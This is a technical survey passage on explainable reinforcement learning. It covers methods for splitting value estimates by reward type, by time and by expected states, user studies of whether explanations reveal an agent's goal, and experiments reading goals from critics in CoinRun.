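MSX<sup>−</sup> is the smallest set of negative differences whose combined size is greater than *v*. In the jump example, removing the coin leaves *v* = 0. The enemy's difference has size 3, which is greater than 0, so MSX<sup>−</sup> contains only that difference. The full explanation is that the coin outweighs the enemy.

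The method shortens the explanation more when there are more reward types. Suppose the differences are +5 for coins, +4 for health, +1 for style, −6 for an enemy and −1 for time. The disadvantages total 7. Coins alone do not exceed this, but coins and health total 9. Without health, the positive half of the explanation would total 5, which is less than the enemy's 6, so the enemy is the only disadvantage that has to be included. The explanation is therefore that coins and health outweigh the enemy, and it leaves out style and time.

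Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this on Lunar Lander, a task in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. The agent receives a reward of 100 for landing and −100 for crashing. It also receives smaller shaping rewards, meant to guide learning, for things like approaching the pad and keeping its speed low. The minimal explanation for firing the main engine close to the pad consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, although one would expect the risk of a crash to dominate there. The pattern was much the same at other points.

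The agent's score and safe landings would not have revealed this about what it was pursuing. The shaping rewards and the landing bonus usually favour the same moves, so a natural next test would be a situation where they conflict.

The split also exposed an error in training. The hybrid agent had large positive values for types of reward that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. It had produced small positive values early on, and later updates amplified them. The error would have been hard to notice in a total that mixes gains and losses.

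### Large values with little influence

The critic in an actor-critic agent can learn a separate value estimate for each type of reward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives the critic one output per reward type, updates each output by the algorithm's usual rule, and sums them to train the actor. The paper applies this method to soft actor-critic, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and treats the bonus as another type of reward.

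A straightforward version of soft actor-critic that split value by reward type learned much worse than the original algorithm. Soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to counter overestimation. Taking the lower estimate separately for each reward type made the total too low. MacGlashan and colleagues instead took all the parts from whichever network had the lower total. They also added a correction for when improving one output would worsen another. Across eight environments, their agents did slightly better overall than ordinary soft actor-critic, so learning the parts need not make an agent worse at its task.

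They also point out that a type of reward can contribute a lot to a Q-value without affecting the choice of action. A lander might expect a large reward for staying upright whatever it does next. In a comparison between two actions this cancels out, but the lander in their version chooses its thrust from a continuous range, so there is no obvious second action to compare. Their influence measure removes one type *i* from the total and records how far the best action moves:

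$$\mathcal{I}_i(s) = \left\lVert \arg\max_a Q(s,a) - \arg\max_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \right\rVert$$

*Q<sub>¬i</sub>* is the total value estimate without reward type *i*. In practice, a single step of the actor's usual training update replaces each search for the best action. A reward type has little influence if its value is nearly the same for every action, or if it favours a particular action but another type outweighs it.

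Ideally, one would compare the agent with one trained optimally without reward *i*. The practical measure keeps the current policy's value estimates and changes only the next action. By this measure, a crash penalty could have almost no influence on a lander that has learned to stay well clear of danger, even though the lander might have learned to fly quite differently without the penalty.

All these numbers come from the critic, but the actor chooses the actions. If the critic values the wrong thing, or the actor has not learned to follow the critic, even an accurate chart of the critic's estimates will give the wrong reason for the agent's action.

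### Splitting by time

A total also conceals when the agent expects its rewards. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces each Q-value with a list of the discounted rewards expected at each coming step:

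| Steps ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes offer 4 points, and the drone prefers to go down only because the coins arrive sooner.

The network has an output for each of the next *N* steps and one more for everything after that. To train it, the algorithm takes the list of outputs for the next state, discounts it, and shifts it along by one place, because a reward that is three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move. It then puts the reward just received in the first place and adds the last two entries together. Towers and colleagues found that training the network on the total alone did not produce the right list, as one would expect, since many lists have the same sum.

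They applied the method to existing Atari agents trained by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. A new network first learned from recordings of the old agent's play, with an incentive to choose the same actions, and then continued learning in the game. With a 25-step list, the new agents averaged 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. The explanations therefore describe the new agent, which is capable but might behave differently from the original where candidate goals conflict.

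In a list of expected rewards over 40 steps, peaks appeared every eight or nine steps in a Space Invaders example and about every 15 in Breakout, which fits how often an agent can hit an alien or a brick. In Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing immediately with doing nothing. The expected reward peaked earlier for firing than for doing nothing, and the two lists then converged. Apparently, the agent could take the same shot a little later and lose almost no reward. A Q-value alone would have shown only that firing was slightly better.

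They also made a separate saliency map for each step in the list. In one Breakout frame, the ball mattered most for the reward expected at the next step, while the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead. These maps are more specific than a map of the whole Q-value, but they have the same limits as other saliency maps.

The timing of predicted reward can occasionally distinguish between goals that nobody has named. If the mouse is in a maze with the cheese five steps away and the corner 15 steps away, a peak in predicted reward at step 5 would suggest that it is going for the cheese, and a peak at step 15 would suggest the corner. This would work only if the value estimate had generalised to the new maze in the same way as the policy, and it would not help if the two targets were equally far away.

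### Belief maps and successor representations

A third way is to split the Q-value by the states that the agent expects to visit. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, train a belief map alongside the Q-values. For each state and action, the map *H*(*s, a*) has an entry for every state–action pair in the environment, which estimates how often the agent will come to that pair in future, with later visits discounted. Its update copies that of Q-learning:

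$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\, H(s_{t+1},a^*) - H(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

*a*<sup>*</sup> is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The update replaces the reward with **1**, a map with a 1 in the entry for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else.

Now let *R* be a map of the same shape that contains the reward for every state–action pair. Multiplying the two maps entry by entry and adding up the results gives the Q-value:

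$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a'] \; R[s',a']$$

Suppose the mouse is three moves from the cheese, the discount factor is 0.9, and only the third move earns a reward, which is 1. The belief map contains 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for the three moves, and the reward map contains 0, 0 and 1. The Q-value is 0.81, and the belief map shows the route it is based on.

Yau and colleagues prove that this identity holds throughout training if both tables start at zero. It holds at the start because both sides are zero. If it holds before an update, multiplying each term of the belief map's update by the reward map turns the **1** term into the current reward and *H*(*s<sub>t+1</sub>, a*<sup>*</sup>) into *Q*(*s<sub>t+1</sub>, a*<sup>*</sup>). The result is the ordinary Q-learning update, so the identity still holds afterwards.

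The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, which start from random weights, so the two sides differ before training begins. Even if they were equal at first, updating a network for one state also changes its outputs for other states, and two separate networks may not change in matching ways. Yau and colleagues nevertheless found that deep versions gave sensible maps in two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a taxi around a grid. For the pole task, they divided the possible states into 162 cells. An Atari game has too many possible screens for a map with one entry per screen, so they suggest using human concepts instead, such as "pinned piece" in chess.

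In their blackjack experiment, they compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past hands. The weaker agent stopped drawing cards too early, and its belief map showed that it did so because it overestimated the risk of going bust. Simulating its future would show how often it actually went bust after taking a card, but not how often it expected to.

Belief maps are closely related to successor representations, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. A successor representation gives the discounted number of future visits to each state under a particular policy. If the rewards change, multiplying the same visits by the new rewards gives that policy's new values. Yau and colleagues add a guarantee that the visits are consistent with the Q-values the agent learned.

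Successor features apply the same idea to chosen quantities instead of individual states. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) uses them with tracking data from 95 matches in Japan's J1 League. It estimates how much of each tactical feature will accumulate after a player's action, then multiplies each total by a weight that reflects how much that feature counts. An analyst who prefers another style of play can change the weights without estimating the totals again.

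But the analyst chooses those weights, so the result measures the players' actions by the analyst's standards and does not show what the players were trying to achieve. Whatever the weights, the totals still describe how the players behaved in the recorded matches. Similarly, one could calculate how much cheese a corner-seeking mouse would collect in a new maze, but this would not show what a mouse trained in that maze would do.

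### How far the impossibility proof reaches

Yau and colleagues also argue that nobody can recover expected outcomes from an agent after it has been trained in the ordinary way. Their theorem concerns environments with more than one optimal policy, and they prove it with a small example. From the starting state *s<sub>0</sub>*, one action leads to *s<sub>1</sub>* and the other to *s<sub>2</sub>*. In each of these states, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other gives a reward of 1, and then the episode ends. Rewards are not discounted.

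The best return is 2 by either route, so both actions in *s<sub>0</sub>* have a Q-value of 2. Someone who knows only that the value of *s<sub>0</sub>* is 2 cannot tell whether the agent expects to go through *s<sub>1</sub>* or *s<sub>2</sub>*. Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training can be guaranteed to give the right answer.

The example depends on the tie. If the best payment at *s<sub>1</sub>* were 2.1, an agent that always picks the highest Q-value would go there, and anyone with the full table of Q-values and a map of where each action leads could trace its whole route. Even with the tie, they could trace the rest of the route once the agent has chosen its first action.

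If we don't know how the environment responds to actions, the problem is broader than the theorem suggests. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Q-value of 0.81 might represent a reward of 0.81 now or a reward of 1 in two steps, whether or not any policies are tied. Towers and colleagues likewise note that nobody can reconstruct their lists from the total.

The proof therefore applies to someone who has only the Q-values. It does not rule out running the finished policy in a simulator to see where it goes, or reading the network's activations, which may contain information about the future that the final Q-values leave out. Yau and colleagues could reply that a simulation shows what will happen, while they want to know what the agent's estimates were based on. This matters for finding faults in training, as in blackjack, but a simulation is more direct evidence of where a finished agent will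 go.

It is also possible to learn the expected outcomes after training, without a simulator that can be started from any state. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, treat a finished policy as a black box and learn from further experience in the environment. The user chooses outcomes of interest, which may be rewards or events such as picking up a passenger. For each outcome *o*, the method learns the expected discounted total up to every step *h*, and subtracts neighbouring totals to isolate a single step:

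$$\gamma^h O_h(s,a) = Q_{o,h}(s,a) - Q_{o,h-1}(s,a)$$

If the outcome is an event, *O<sub>h</sub>* is the probability that it happens at step *h*. The method can learn from exploratory actions as well as the policy's own, so it can estimate what would follow an action the policy would not take.

They tested it on a taxi that has to deliver a passenger and can run out of fuel, with traffic that sometimes delays it. From one starting position with 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed a likely pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, they showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger from about step 18. Comparing the predictions thus showed the fuel level below which the policy refuels first.

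These probabilities let us split the value estimate by time and reward type together. A successful drop-off earns 20, so if the probability of one at step 9 were 0.8, drop-offs would contribute 16 to the reward expected at that step. Repeating this calculation for every event and step shows what the taxi is likely to be rewarded for and when.

Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predictions with exact probabilities and concluded that the explanations were reliable. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, but the largest errors were 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and about 0.2 to 0.78 for other actions, depending on the event. An error of 0.78 in a probability could reverse an explanation. A user who asks why the agent did not do something else needs the predictions for the actions the policy did not choose.

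### Goals that have no bar

When an agent learns a split by reward type, the designer has to name the types before training, which is a serious limitation for anyone looking for an unintended goal. The mouse was rewarded only for cheese, so its chart would have a single bar, labelled "cheese". If the cheese is now in a side passage, but the mouse has also learned to assign a high value to the corner, it may walk past the cheese because the "cheese" bar is higher for the move towards the corner. Someone who trusted the label would conclude that the mouse was looking for cheese.

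Adding a bar for the corner would not help. The corner itself never gave any reward, so its correct value is zero whether or not the mouse is seeking it. Splitting the reward by location, as van Seijen and colleagues did with fruit, would not help either. All the reward in training arrived in the corner, so the corner's bar would account for all the value even if the mouse was seeking cheese.

An algorithm can also learn the reward types. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) presents a method that learns to divide a reward into parts such that pursuing one does not also earn another. Nobody has to name the parts in advance, but they are still parts of the training reward, and a person has to interpret them afterwards. In the mouse's training mazes, "reward for cheese" and "reward for reaching the corner" would describe the same part equally well.

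Language models can now name the components of a reward. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses several language-model agents to answer questions about a trained policy. One of them rewrites the code of the training reward so that it returns each component separately, and gives each component a short name. If the new code fails to run, another model suggests corrections. The components should add up to the original reward, so a user can check the new code by running both versions on the same data.

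The system then simulates the policy and adds up each type of reward over time, so its chart shows the simulated results and does not depend on a learned critic. Kim and colleagues demonstrated it on an agent that controls the water levels in two connected tanks by adjusting pumps. The reward penalises errors in each level and abrupt changes to the pumps. When a user asked what the agent was trying to achieve in the long run, the system answered that the agent was first correcting the level in the second tank, accepting some penalty for pump adjustments, and would then balance all its objectives.

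That is a reasonable summary of the simulated rewards. But the chart behind it contains only the components of the training reward, so the summary would use those terms even if the agent had learned to pursue something else. Using GPT-4.1, the system matched questions to the right kind of explanation about 97% of the time, which shows that it can choose a suitable tool. Testing whether it can identify an agent's goal would require an agent known to be pursuing something outside its training reward.

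Ruggeri and colleagues' event predictions avoid part of this problem, because an event does not have to earn reward. A researcher who suspected that the mouse was seeking the corner could define "reaches the cheese" and "reaches the corner" as separate events, and learn the probability of each from mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. For the mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained, the predicted probability of reaching the corner should then be higher than that of reaching the cheese. But, as with a probe, the researcher would have to think of the corner first.

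## Whether explanations let people name an agent's goal

A researcher who already suspects that the mouse is heading for the corner can look for signs of this in an explanation. But people who debug agents often start with no particular goal in mind, so it matters whether an explanation can lead them to the right one. One test is to train several agents on different rewards, show people explanations of one agent's decisions, and ask them which goal it is pursuing.

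*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes this test as one of several objective measures of an explanation. Researchers can mark the answers easily because they chose the rewards, but they have to train a separate agent for each goal. Many earlier studies asked people about something more immediate than the agent's goal. Iyer and colleagues, for example, tested whether people could use object saliency maps to predict Pac-Man's next move. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reviewed several such experiments and concluded that there was no comprehensive way to assess how well people understand an agent's reward.

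### Four agents in Ms. Pac-Man

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran the test with 100 people. (XRL is short for explainable reinforcement learning.) They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with its own reward:

- Eat dots: 1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: 1 for each energy pill, which makes the ghosts edible for a while, and 1 for each ghost.
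- Survive: 0.5 for every time step alive.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for every time step alive.

The last goal makes no sense for a human player. The researchers included it to see whether people could recognise an irrational goal as well as a rational one.

In each question, participants saw a screen from the game and an explanation of one agent's decision, and picked the agent's goal from the list of four. They answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. The first was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. The second was temporal reward decomposition, presented as a chart and a description of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps. The third was a sentence stating the agent's next action, and the fourth was a SARFA saliency map, which highlights what most influenced that action. Each screen appeared with explanations of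 all four agents, so participants couldn't identify the goal from the screen alone, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Felt understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Temporal reward decomposition | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
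| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Confident answers are those that participants marked "confident" or "very confident".

With 400 answers for each type of explanation, guessing would rarely produce a score more than about four percentage points from 25%. The scores for the next action and the saliency maps are within that range. With the videos, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of the four questions right, compared with 5 to 9 for each of the other types and about 5 expected from guessing.

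### What people mistook for what

Most of temporal reward decomposition's advantage came from one goal. Participants correctly identified the agent trying to lose a life in 50.5% of cases, but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. The life-losing agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign alone. That clue depended on how the researchers had written the reward. If they had given the agent a reward of 1 for losing a life, discounting would still have made a quick death the best plan, but the chart would have contained no negative numbers.

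A steady reward at every step should in principle have identified the agent whose goal was to survive almost as clearly, because dots, pills and ghosts bring reward at irregular intervals. But participants identified that goal at close to chance. Towers and colleagues point out that participants would have had to work out which pattern of rewards each goal would produce.

When participants saw only the next action, they did best on the surviving agent, at 46.5%. But they answered "survive" to 144 of the 400 questions, so guessing "survive" at the same rate would have been right on 36% of the survival questions. The researchers suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was surviving or eating dots rather than trying to die. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants chose "lose a life" 86 times but "eat energy pills and ghosts" only 59 times, the fewest of any answer.

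The errors with the videos are easier to understand. Participants recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but they also mistook the dot-eating agent for it more often (46 answers) than they identified the dot-eating agent correctly (41). An agent clearing the maze of dots will also run over energy pills. For the agent trying to lose a life, 45 answers were correct and 28 were "eat energy pills and ghosts". In a short clip, running at a ghost to die can look much like running at it to eat it.

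With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers and colleagues conclude that people and the network disagreed about which features matter for a given goal. That may be true, but random guessing would also make the most popular answer wrong for all four agents about a third of the time. A simpler interpretation is that people learned almost nothing about the goal from the maps.

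Saliency maps have done better at showing people what an agent looks at. In the hint-pixel experiment by Greydanus and colleagues, 68% of people who watched the copying agent without maps thought it relied mainly on the ball. With maps, 68% correctly named the hint pixels.

### Confidence and felt understanding

More than half of the answers based on the next action were confident, and those answers were right only 28% of the time. Participants felt they understood these explanations almost as well as the videos, although their accuracy was 24 points lower. They rated temporal reward decomposition lowest for understanding, but it came second in accuracy. Accuracy rose noticeably with confidence only for the videos, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

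One likely reason is that a simple explanation is easy to understand even when it gives little information about the goal. "The agent moves left" is easy to follow, but a move to the left can be made to fit any of the four goals. The survey asked how well each explanation had helped people understand the goal, but some participants may have rated how easy the explanation was to read.

The researchers acknowledge that several participants found the task or the explanations confusing, that the study had no attention checks after the opening questions, and that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. These problems probably lowered the scores, but they do not readily explain why the videos did so much better than everything else.

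Whether the videos count as explanations is debatable, since they mostly let people watch the agent. Gyevnar and Towers recommend comparing every explanation with a "no explanation" condition, and say that a description of the next action can serve as that condition. By that standard, temporal reward decomposition helped a little and SARFA did not help. A more demanding comparison would be an ordinary clip of the agent playing on from the screen in question. If people did as well with that clip as with the selected training videos, the selection method would have added nothing.

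### Reward bars and agents' priorities

Earlier studies suggest that people can learn something about an agent's priorities from reward bars, which show how much reward of each type the agent expects. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), 124 people with no background in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

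Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group, but the bars may still help without the maps. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars did significantly better than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the benefit of the maps was less certain (p = 0.086). With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the bars alone.

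Seeing both explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move. At three of the decision points, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues took care to make the explanations complete and accurate, but some participants had more information than they could use.

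Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people more directly about agents' goals. They trained agents with different priorities in a driving game and in Pac-Man, and analysed answers from 127 and 159 people respectively. For each pair of rewards, such as speeding up and changing lanes, participants said which one had higher priority for the agent, or that the two were equal. Some participants saw policy summaries, which show the agent at moments when its choice of action greatly affects its expected reward. Others saw randomly chosen moments from its play. Half of the conditions included reward bars.

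The bars improved people's answers in both games, while the summaries helped only in Pac-Man. The two together seemed most useful when an agent's priorities were close. One driving agent received a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw both the summary and the bars ranked its priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for random situations with bars, 26% for the summary alone and 18% for random situations alone. Adding the bars did not raise people's confidence or satisfaction.

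The Pac-Man result is weaker evidence than it looks. Ordinary pills are so numerous that an agent may concentrate on them even if each is worth little, so the researchers could not use the reward function to determine the correct ranking and instead observed each agent's Q-values and actions over several games. The bars also show Q-values, so they gave participants some of the information that had determined the correct answers. Septon and colleagues accept that the bars may have been too well suited to the task. They also used the hybrid reward architecture, which gave misleading values in CliffWorld.

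In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) showed people what would have happened over the next few steps if a driving agent had taken its second-best action. In two studies, people ranked agents' preferences better when they saw these outcomes together with bars showing the agent's expected rewards than when they saw either alone.

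### Hunting, eating and altered screens

Some explanations do not require a reward that splits into parts. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained one small Pac-Man agent to eat food and another to hunt the ghost. Their method groups game states connected by likely paths under the agent's policy, then picks out "strategic states", which lie on many of the paths out of each group. In a grid of four rooms, for example, the strategic states are the doorways. The comparison method, based on a decision tree, showed rules for when the agent takes each action.

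Participants judged whether each explanation came from the agent that hunted or the one that ate, or marked it as unclear. After the researchers removed 5 apparent duplicates from 37 responses, participants were significantly more accurate with strategic states than with rules (p = 0.01). They marked fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% of the rules. If "unclear" counted as wrong, this difference alone could account for about ten percentage points of the accuracy gap, because people who guessed between the two goals would have been right half the time. Participants also preferred the explanations that helped them more, so preference and accuracy sometimes agree.

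In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), Huber, Demmler and colleagues used a generative network to change Pac-Man screens as little as possible so that the agent should choose a different action. If the agent avoids a pill on the real screen but goes for it when a ghost is removed, it was probably avoiding the ghost. Participants saw five screens for each of three agents and selected the objects that mattered most to the agent's strategy. They averaged 1.65 out of 3 with these altered screens, 1.18 with those from an older method, and 0.80 without any.

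When the researchers gave the altered screens back to the agents, however, only 46% to 59% of those made by the new method produced the intended action, compared with 20% to 28% for the older method. People seemed to learn something about the agents' strategies from explanations that were often wrong about the agents' actions. Perhaps noticing which objects kept changing was enough. Excluding some participants may also have exaggerated the benefit. The researchers removed people who never looked at the altered screens, among others, which left 23 of 30 in the group with the new method but all 30 in the control group.

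The altered screens did not help people choose which agent would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues explain that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An agent that chases ghosts may die sooner but still score more, because ghosts are worth so many points.

An explanation can therefore be accurate but too hard to read, as the full set of maps and bars was for some of Anderson and colleagues' participants, or easy to read but inaccurate. A user study measures accuracy and readability together, so participants may score low even when an expert might have found the goal in the explanation. They may also score high when the explanation is not faithful to the network, so faithfulness needs a separate check, such as feeding the altered screens back to the agent.

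### Newer studies

No direct replication of the Ms. Pac-Man study seems to have appeared by December 2026, but several newer studies have tested related abilities. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a language model wrote summaries of agents' behaviour from logs of their play. People preferred these to video summaries and were at least as good at matching them to the right agent. However, people can tell agents apart without identifying their goals. Two of the agents in the study had the same goal, unlocking a door, and differed in how far they could see.

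In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen a few steps later. All eight answers were correct when the players had a graph of how the numbers of different units affected one another, compared with four of eight when they had a simpler explanation and could look back at earlier states. The researchers describe this evidence as exploratory. Participants in *ReShap* (2026) worked out an agent's next action from a readable version of its policy and rated how much they trusted it. *BXRL* (2026) proposes explaining recurring patterns of behaviour instead of single actions, but leaves open whether such explanations improve people's understanding.

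### The list of candidates and the correct answer

Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study chose from a list of four goals that the researchers had designed to produce visibly different behaviour, but someone debugging an agent has no such list. If the only options for the mouse in the maze were "find the cheese", "explore the maze" and "avoid the walls", nobody could choose "reach the corner", even with a perfect explanation.

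Anderson and colleagues' study suggests how much harder it is to answer an open-ended question. Their agent's value estimates were faulty because they included large penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned with Sarsa, so the estimates still reflected its random attacks on allies during training. Only 8 of the 124 participants mentioned the fault in their descriptions. All 8 had seen the reward bars, which made the fault possible to notice, but most people who saw the bars did not mention it.

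It is also difficult to decide which answer is correct. Towers and colleagues treated each agent's training reward as its goal. This is reasonable for their four agents, whose rewards produce very different play, but it would fail for agents that pursue something other than their reward, which are the ones that most need explaining. The correct answer for the corner-seeking mouse would be "cheese", and a participant who recognised that it was heading for the corner would be marked wrong.

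The training videos, which did best in Ms. Pac-Man, would also be of little use for this mouse, because every clip would show it running to the top-right corner and finding the cheese there. A better user study would include a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking one, both trained on the same reward. The researchers would score participants' answers against how each mouse behaves when the cheese is not in the corner, without showing participants those runs.

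## Reading goals from the critic

A researcher who has the trained network can examine it directly instead of inferring the agent's goal from clips of its play. If the agent has a critic, the researcher can check what makes the critic's value estimate rise. If the estimate rises when cheese appears in the maze, the critic has learned to predict reward from cheese. The agent may still not be pursuing cheese. Experiments on the video game CoinRun show that a critic can predict reward from an object that the agent does not pursue.

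### Adding and removing an object

The method needs a trained critic *V*, a scene and an object that might be the goal. The researcher runs the critic on the scene with the object and again on the same scene without it, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta V = V(s_{\text{with}}) - V(s_{\text{without}})$$

One scene proves little, so the researcher repeats this over many scenes and also varies the rival candidate. For the mouse in the maze, the rival to the cheese is the corner. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1, two possible critics would give these estimates:

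| Maze | Critic that relies on the cheese | Critic that relies on the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 15 steps away | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Cheese in a side passage, 5 steps away | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| No cheese | 0 | 0.86 |

The first row is an ordinary training maze, so only the other rows can distinguish the two critics. But a real critic might rely on both features and give values in between.

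A positive difference does not always indicate a goal. A key that opens the way to the cheese would also raise a good critic's estimate, because it makes the reward easier to reach.

### Coins and walls in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent must get past buzzsaws, enemies and pits to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's estimate amounts to the probability of collecting it, discounted for delay.

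In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to read such a critic. They trained a network with outputs for both the policy and the value, and divided the value estimate among the activations of a hidden layer. If *A* stands for the activations and *F* for the part of the network that turns them into a value, the method raises the activations from zero to their actual size and adds up the effect of each one along the way:

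$$\text{attribution} = A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\, d\alpha$$

The results sum to *F*(*A*) − *F*(0), so they account for the whole estimate apart from a fixed baseline. Hilton and colleagues then grouped the activations into a few features, several of which detected particular kinds of object. Coins usually had positive attribution, which the researchers called "good news", and enemies had negative attribution.

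The features also explained some of the critic's errors. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

To test their reading, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that later layers could no longer receive the buzzsaw feature. Over 10,000 levels, the share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws, since making them invisible raised the figure to 32.20%. But it showed that a feature found through the value estimate also affected the agent's actions, which is possible because the two outputs shared nearly all of the network.

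They made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins. They also noticed that every level ends with both a coin and a long wall, which is a reason to be careful when interpreting attributions to coins. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both would give the same estimate in every training level, but different attributions. In a slightly different version of the game, the network they published ignores a coin placed elsewhere and carries on to the end of the level, unless it runs into the coin by accident.

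Langosco and colleagues tested whether the critic's estimates depended on the coin or on the end of the level. They trained an agent on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they averaged the critic's estimates over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

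The informative images are those that could not occur in training. Images from halfway through a level normally show no coin, because it is still off the screen. But a critic that relied on the coin should have given a low estimate at the end of a level with no coin, and a high one when a coin appeared halfway. The result does not rule out a small effect, since the averages have margins of error.

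Langosco and colleagues also made gradient maps of the value estimate, much like Jacobian saliency maps. In these maps, the end wall was at least as bright as the coin. From the maps alone, they concluded only that the wall seemed more important and that the coin might still matter somewhat. They relied on the size of the gradients because the signs were hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value. The comparison of images is easier to interpret because it measures the effect of a whole coin, in a known direction.

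### The agent that walked through the wall

These results might suggest that the agent's goal was to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the agent were pursuing the position the critic rated highest, it should have stayed there or come back after passing through the wall.

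In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, the agent instead walked through it and kept going right. The critic had apparently learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Both are proxies for reaching the coin, and nothing in training distinguished them.

The peak alone is weaker evidence than it may seem. Value should be highest just before a reward arrives, so even an agent that followed its critic perfectly might take one more step in the direction that used to bring the coin. It is harder to explain why the agent never turned back after the estimate fell. But the region beyond the wall was new to both actor and critic, so the test shows how each generalised, not whether they conflict in ordinary levels.

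### How the critic shapes the actor

The two can differ because of the way the critic enters training. In the simplest case, the training algorithm scores an action by how much better things turned out than the critic had estimated:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the mouse is five steps from the cheese, where an accurate critic gives 0.951. A step towards the cheese leads to a state worth 0.961 and scores 0.99 × 0.961 − 0.951 ≈ 0, which means it was as good as expected. A step away leads to a state worth 0.941 and scores −0.019, which makes the actor less likely to repeat it. Practical algorithms combine such scores over several steps. After training, the actor runs without these scores.

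The actor therefore receives only the critic's numbers, not the features they are based on. A critic that relies on the cheese and one that relies on the corner give the same numbers in every training maze, so they would train the actor in the same way. The actor could come to rely on either feature, or on something else. Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic learned different proxies even though they shared their image-processing layers, with separate layers on top.

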